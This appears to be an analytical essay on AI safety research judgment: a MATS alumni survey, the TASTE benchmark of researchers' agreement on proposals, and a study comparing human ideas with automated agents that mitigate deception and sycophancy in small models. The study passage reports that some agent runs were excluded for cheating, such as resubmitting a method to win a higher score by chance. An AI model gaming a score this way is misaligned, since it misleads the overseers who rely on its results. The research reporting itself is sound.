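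MATS surveyed its former fellows in 2025, and 123 responded. In every cohort, at least 83 per cent of respondents reported working at an AI safety organisation. People who have left the field have less reason to answer, so the true share is probably lower. But respondents don't seem to have been unusually productive, since about 74 per cent of those from cohorts 6 and 7 reported a publication, close to the 76 per cent in MATS's records for those cohorts.

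Thirty-two survey respondents said MATS had helped them with research or technical skill. Respondents mentioned a stronger CV, professional connections or a reference from a mentor a total of 75 times. A fellowship can therefore help someone get a job, even one judging others, without improving their judgment much.

MATS's published results group people by education level, test scores and the relevance of their research experience. No comparison of physicists, neuroscientists, mathematicians and computer scientists has been found, so it is still unknown whether people from one of these fields learn to judge interpretability research faster than the others.

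### How often experienced researchers agree

A newcomer's judgment is easiest to measure if experienced researchers agree on what good judgment is. Baig and colleagues measured how much researchers agree while building TASTE, a benchmark for whether AI models can judge research proposals. They recruited ten AI safety researchers with six months to four years of experience, and had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals in response to 45 questions.

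Four of the researchers scored the proposals for each question, first alone and then after discussing their disagreements in pairs. To measure agreement, Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two people in the other pair, since the two pairs couldn't have talked each other into agreeing.

Before discussion, researchers preferred the same proposal 53 per cent of the time, when chance alone would give 50 per cent. After discussion, they agreed 49 per cent of the time. Agreement was higher, at 68 per cent, in the 65 of 353 comparisons where a researcher described their judgment as strongly confident. Discussion seems to have helped researchers recognise which of their judgments were reliable, without increasing agreement overall.

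Agreement might have been low even among researchers with good taste, because one model wrote all the proposals and those for the same question may have been too close in quality to separate easily. When a confident researcher scored two such proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale, agreement rose to 83 per cent, though on only about 19 comparisons.

The team also analysed recordings of the discussions to find out why people had disagreed:

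| Cause of disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations, for example about how well a technique would generalise | 23% |
| Different weight on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher didn't know about earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far the proposal had to answer the question | 5% |
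| Other | 19% |

Careful reading would resolve some of these disagreements, and knowing the literature would resolve others. A physicist new to the field would be at a disadvantage where the literature matters, but not where careful reading is enough. Different expectations about results are harder to resolve because someone would have to run the experiments. Even complete results might not settle how to weigh novelty against tractability, so a newcomer who disagrees with a mentor about that isn't necessarily wrong.

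To build the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals that one strongly confident researcher had scored at least two points apart after discussion. They also limited how often any proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs. The correct answer for each pair is whichever proposal that researcher preferred. The team estimated that another expert would give the same answer 77 per cent of the time, based on 85 of the pairs and on scores from researchers who hadn't discussed the proposals with the first one.

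The 77 per cent figure comes from unusually clear cases, so it doesn't show how often an experienced researcher is right about proposals in general. It also measures only agreement with a colleague, because nobody carried out the projects to see which turned out better. Researchers who shared a mistaken view of what matters could still score very highly.

The best AI model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the chosen answer 60 per cent of the time, and the others did no better than chance. Fable 5 scored 48 per cent when it did little reasoning, so thinking for longer seems to have helped. The models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Removing the question raised their accuracy by 17 percentage points on pairs that shared a question, but there were only 18 of those pairs.

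These results also complicate Nanda's advice to predict what a mentor will say. With agreement this low, a newcomer who learns to predict one mentor perfectly may have learned that person's preferences more than how to judge research. Predicting several mentors and noticing where they agree would be safer. Predicting experimental results would be better still, since those don't depend on anyone's preferences.

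### Human ideas against automated search

In their August 2026 study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner scored ideas by the results of trying them. They had AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, including deception, sycophancy and leaking private information. For each problem, five agents spent up to 48 hours searching the literature, proposing and testing training methods, and sharing the results.

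The score for each benchmark was the share of the gap to perfect behaviour that a method closed:

$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{\text{score after training} - \text{score before}}{1 - \text{score before}}$$

A model that improved from 0.6 to 0.9 would have closed 0.3 of a gap of 0.4, or 75 per cent. The team combined the results from three to five benchmarks using the geometric mean, which gives uneven results a lower score. A method that closed 90, 90 and 10 per cent of the gap on three benchmarks would get about 43 per cent overall, and one that failed completely on any benchmark would get zero. The evaluation also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

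For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to come up with a method. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap and the researchers 20 per cent.

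The agents were also much cheaper than a researcher, whose time cost $1,200 for eight hours. Each agent cost about $4 an hour to run, so five working for 6.4 hours would cost about $130, not counting the computing power to train the models.

However, the researchers submitted an idea and never saw how it performed, whereas the agents tried about 150 methods and could improve on whatever worked. The scoring increased this disadvantage, because a good idea could get zero if it failed on one benchmark or slightly damaged the model's other abilities. A researcher might have fixed either problem after seeing the first result. On three of the seven problems, no human idea that passed the check on general abilities scored above zero.

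Taking the best of 150 attempts also overstates the agents' performance. Suppose all 150 methods were equally good, with a true score of 0.50, and each measurement was typically off by 0.05. The highest measured score would then be about 0.63. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this bias and don't treat the result as a direct comparison between people and AI. The agents' methods also worked on unseen benchmarks, so their improvements were real, but this doesn't make the comparison with the researchers any fairer.

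A second experiment avoids some of these problems. Chen and colleagues started 30 new runs from one human idea each and compared them with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. Both groups did about equally well. Giving five agents five different human ideas didn't help either. Chen and colleagues suggest that current agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers on problems like these.

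This is fairly good evidence that a single idea from an expert isn't worth much when agents can quickly test many ideas against a clear score. Chen and colleagues point out that it doesn't show human ideas are worthless, because both groups of agents began by reading a survey of published research. The agents could also abandon the human idea after giving it a fair try, so a poor one did little harm, and they might have found a good one on their own.

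The human ideas weren't especially original by the study's measure. The blog version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner), describes agents that could use a method only if an AI judge found it novel enough. The winning method's novelty score rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy, while the human ideas scored 36. An AI judge may rate novelty differently from an experienced researcher, and the TASTE results are a reason to be cautious about its scores.

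People made most of the difficult judgments before the agents started. The study's designers decided which behaviours mattered, which benchmarks measured them and what counted as cheating. The choice of benchmarks was important because agents that optimised only one of them didn't find methods that worked more widely. The team also excluded 2.4 per cent of 1,601 runs because the agents had cheated, for example by resubmitting the same method to try to get a higher score by chance.

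Interpretability research often lacks a trustworthy metric. Automated researchers could probably have lowered the reconstruction error of DeepMind's sparse autoencoders faster than people did, but someone would still have had to ask whether doing so was useful.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that AI safety research includes important tasks with no clear test of success, and that automated research on them could contain systematic errors that neither people nor AI systems notice. Everyone would then be confident in a wrong result, even if the AI had not tried to deceive them. Chen and colleagues cite this concern as a reason for choosing problems with benchmarks.

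Their data could be used for a better test of human judgment. Researchers from different fields could read short descriptions of the agents' methods and predict which ones would still work on unseen benchmarks and larger models. Unlike TASTE, this test would have right answers that don't depend on another expert's opinion. Testing newcomers when they enter the field and again after six months, a year and two years would show how quickly they improve and whether physicists or neuroscientists start out ahead.
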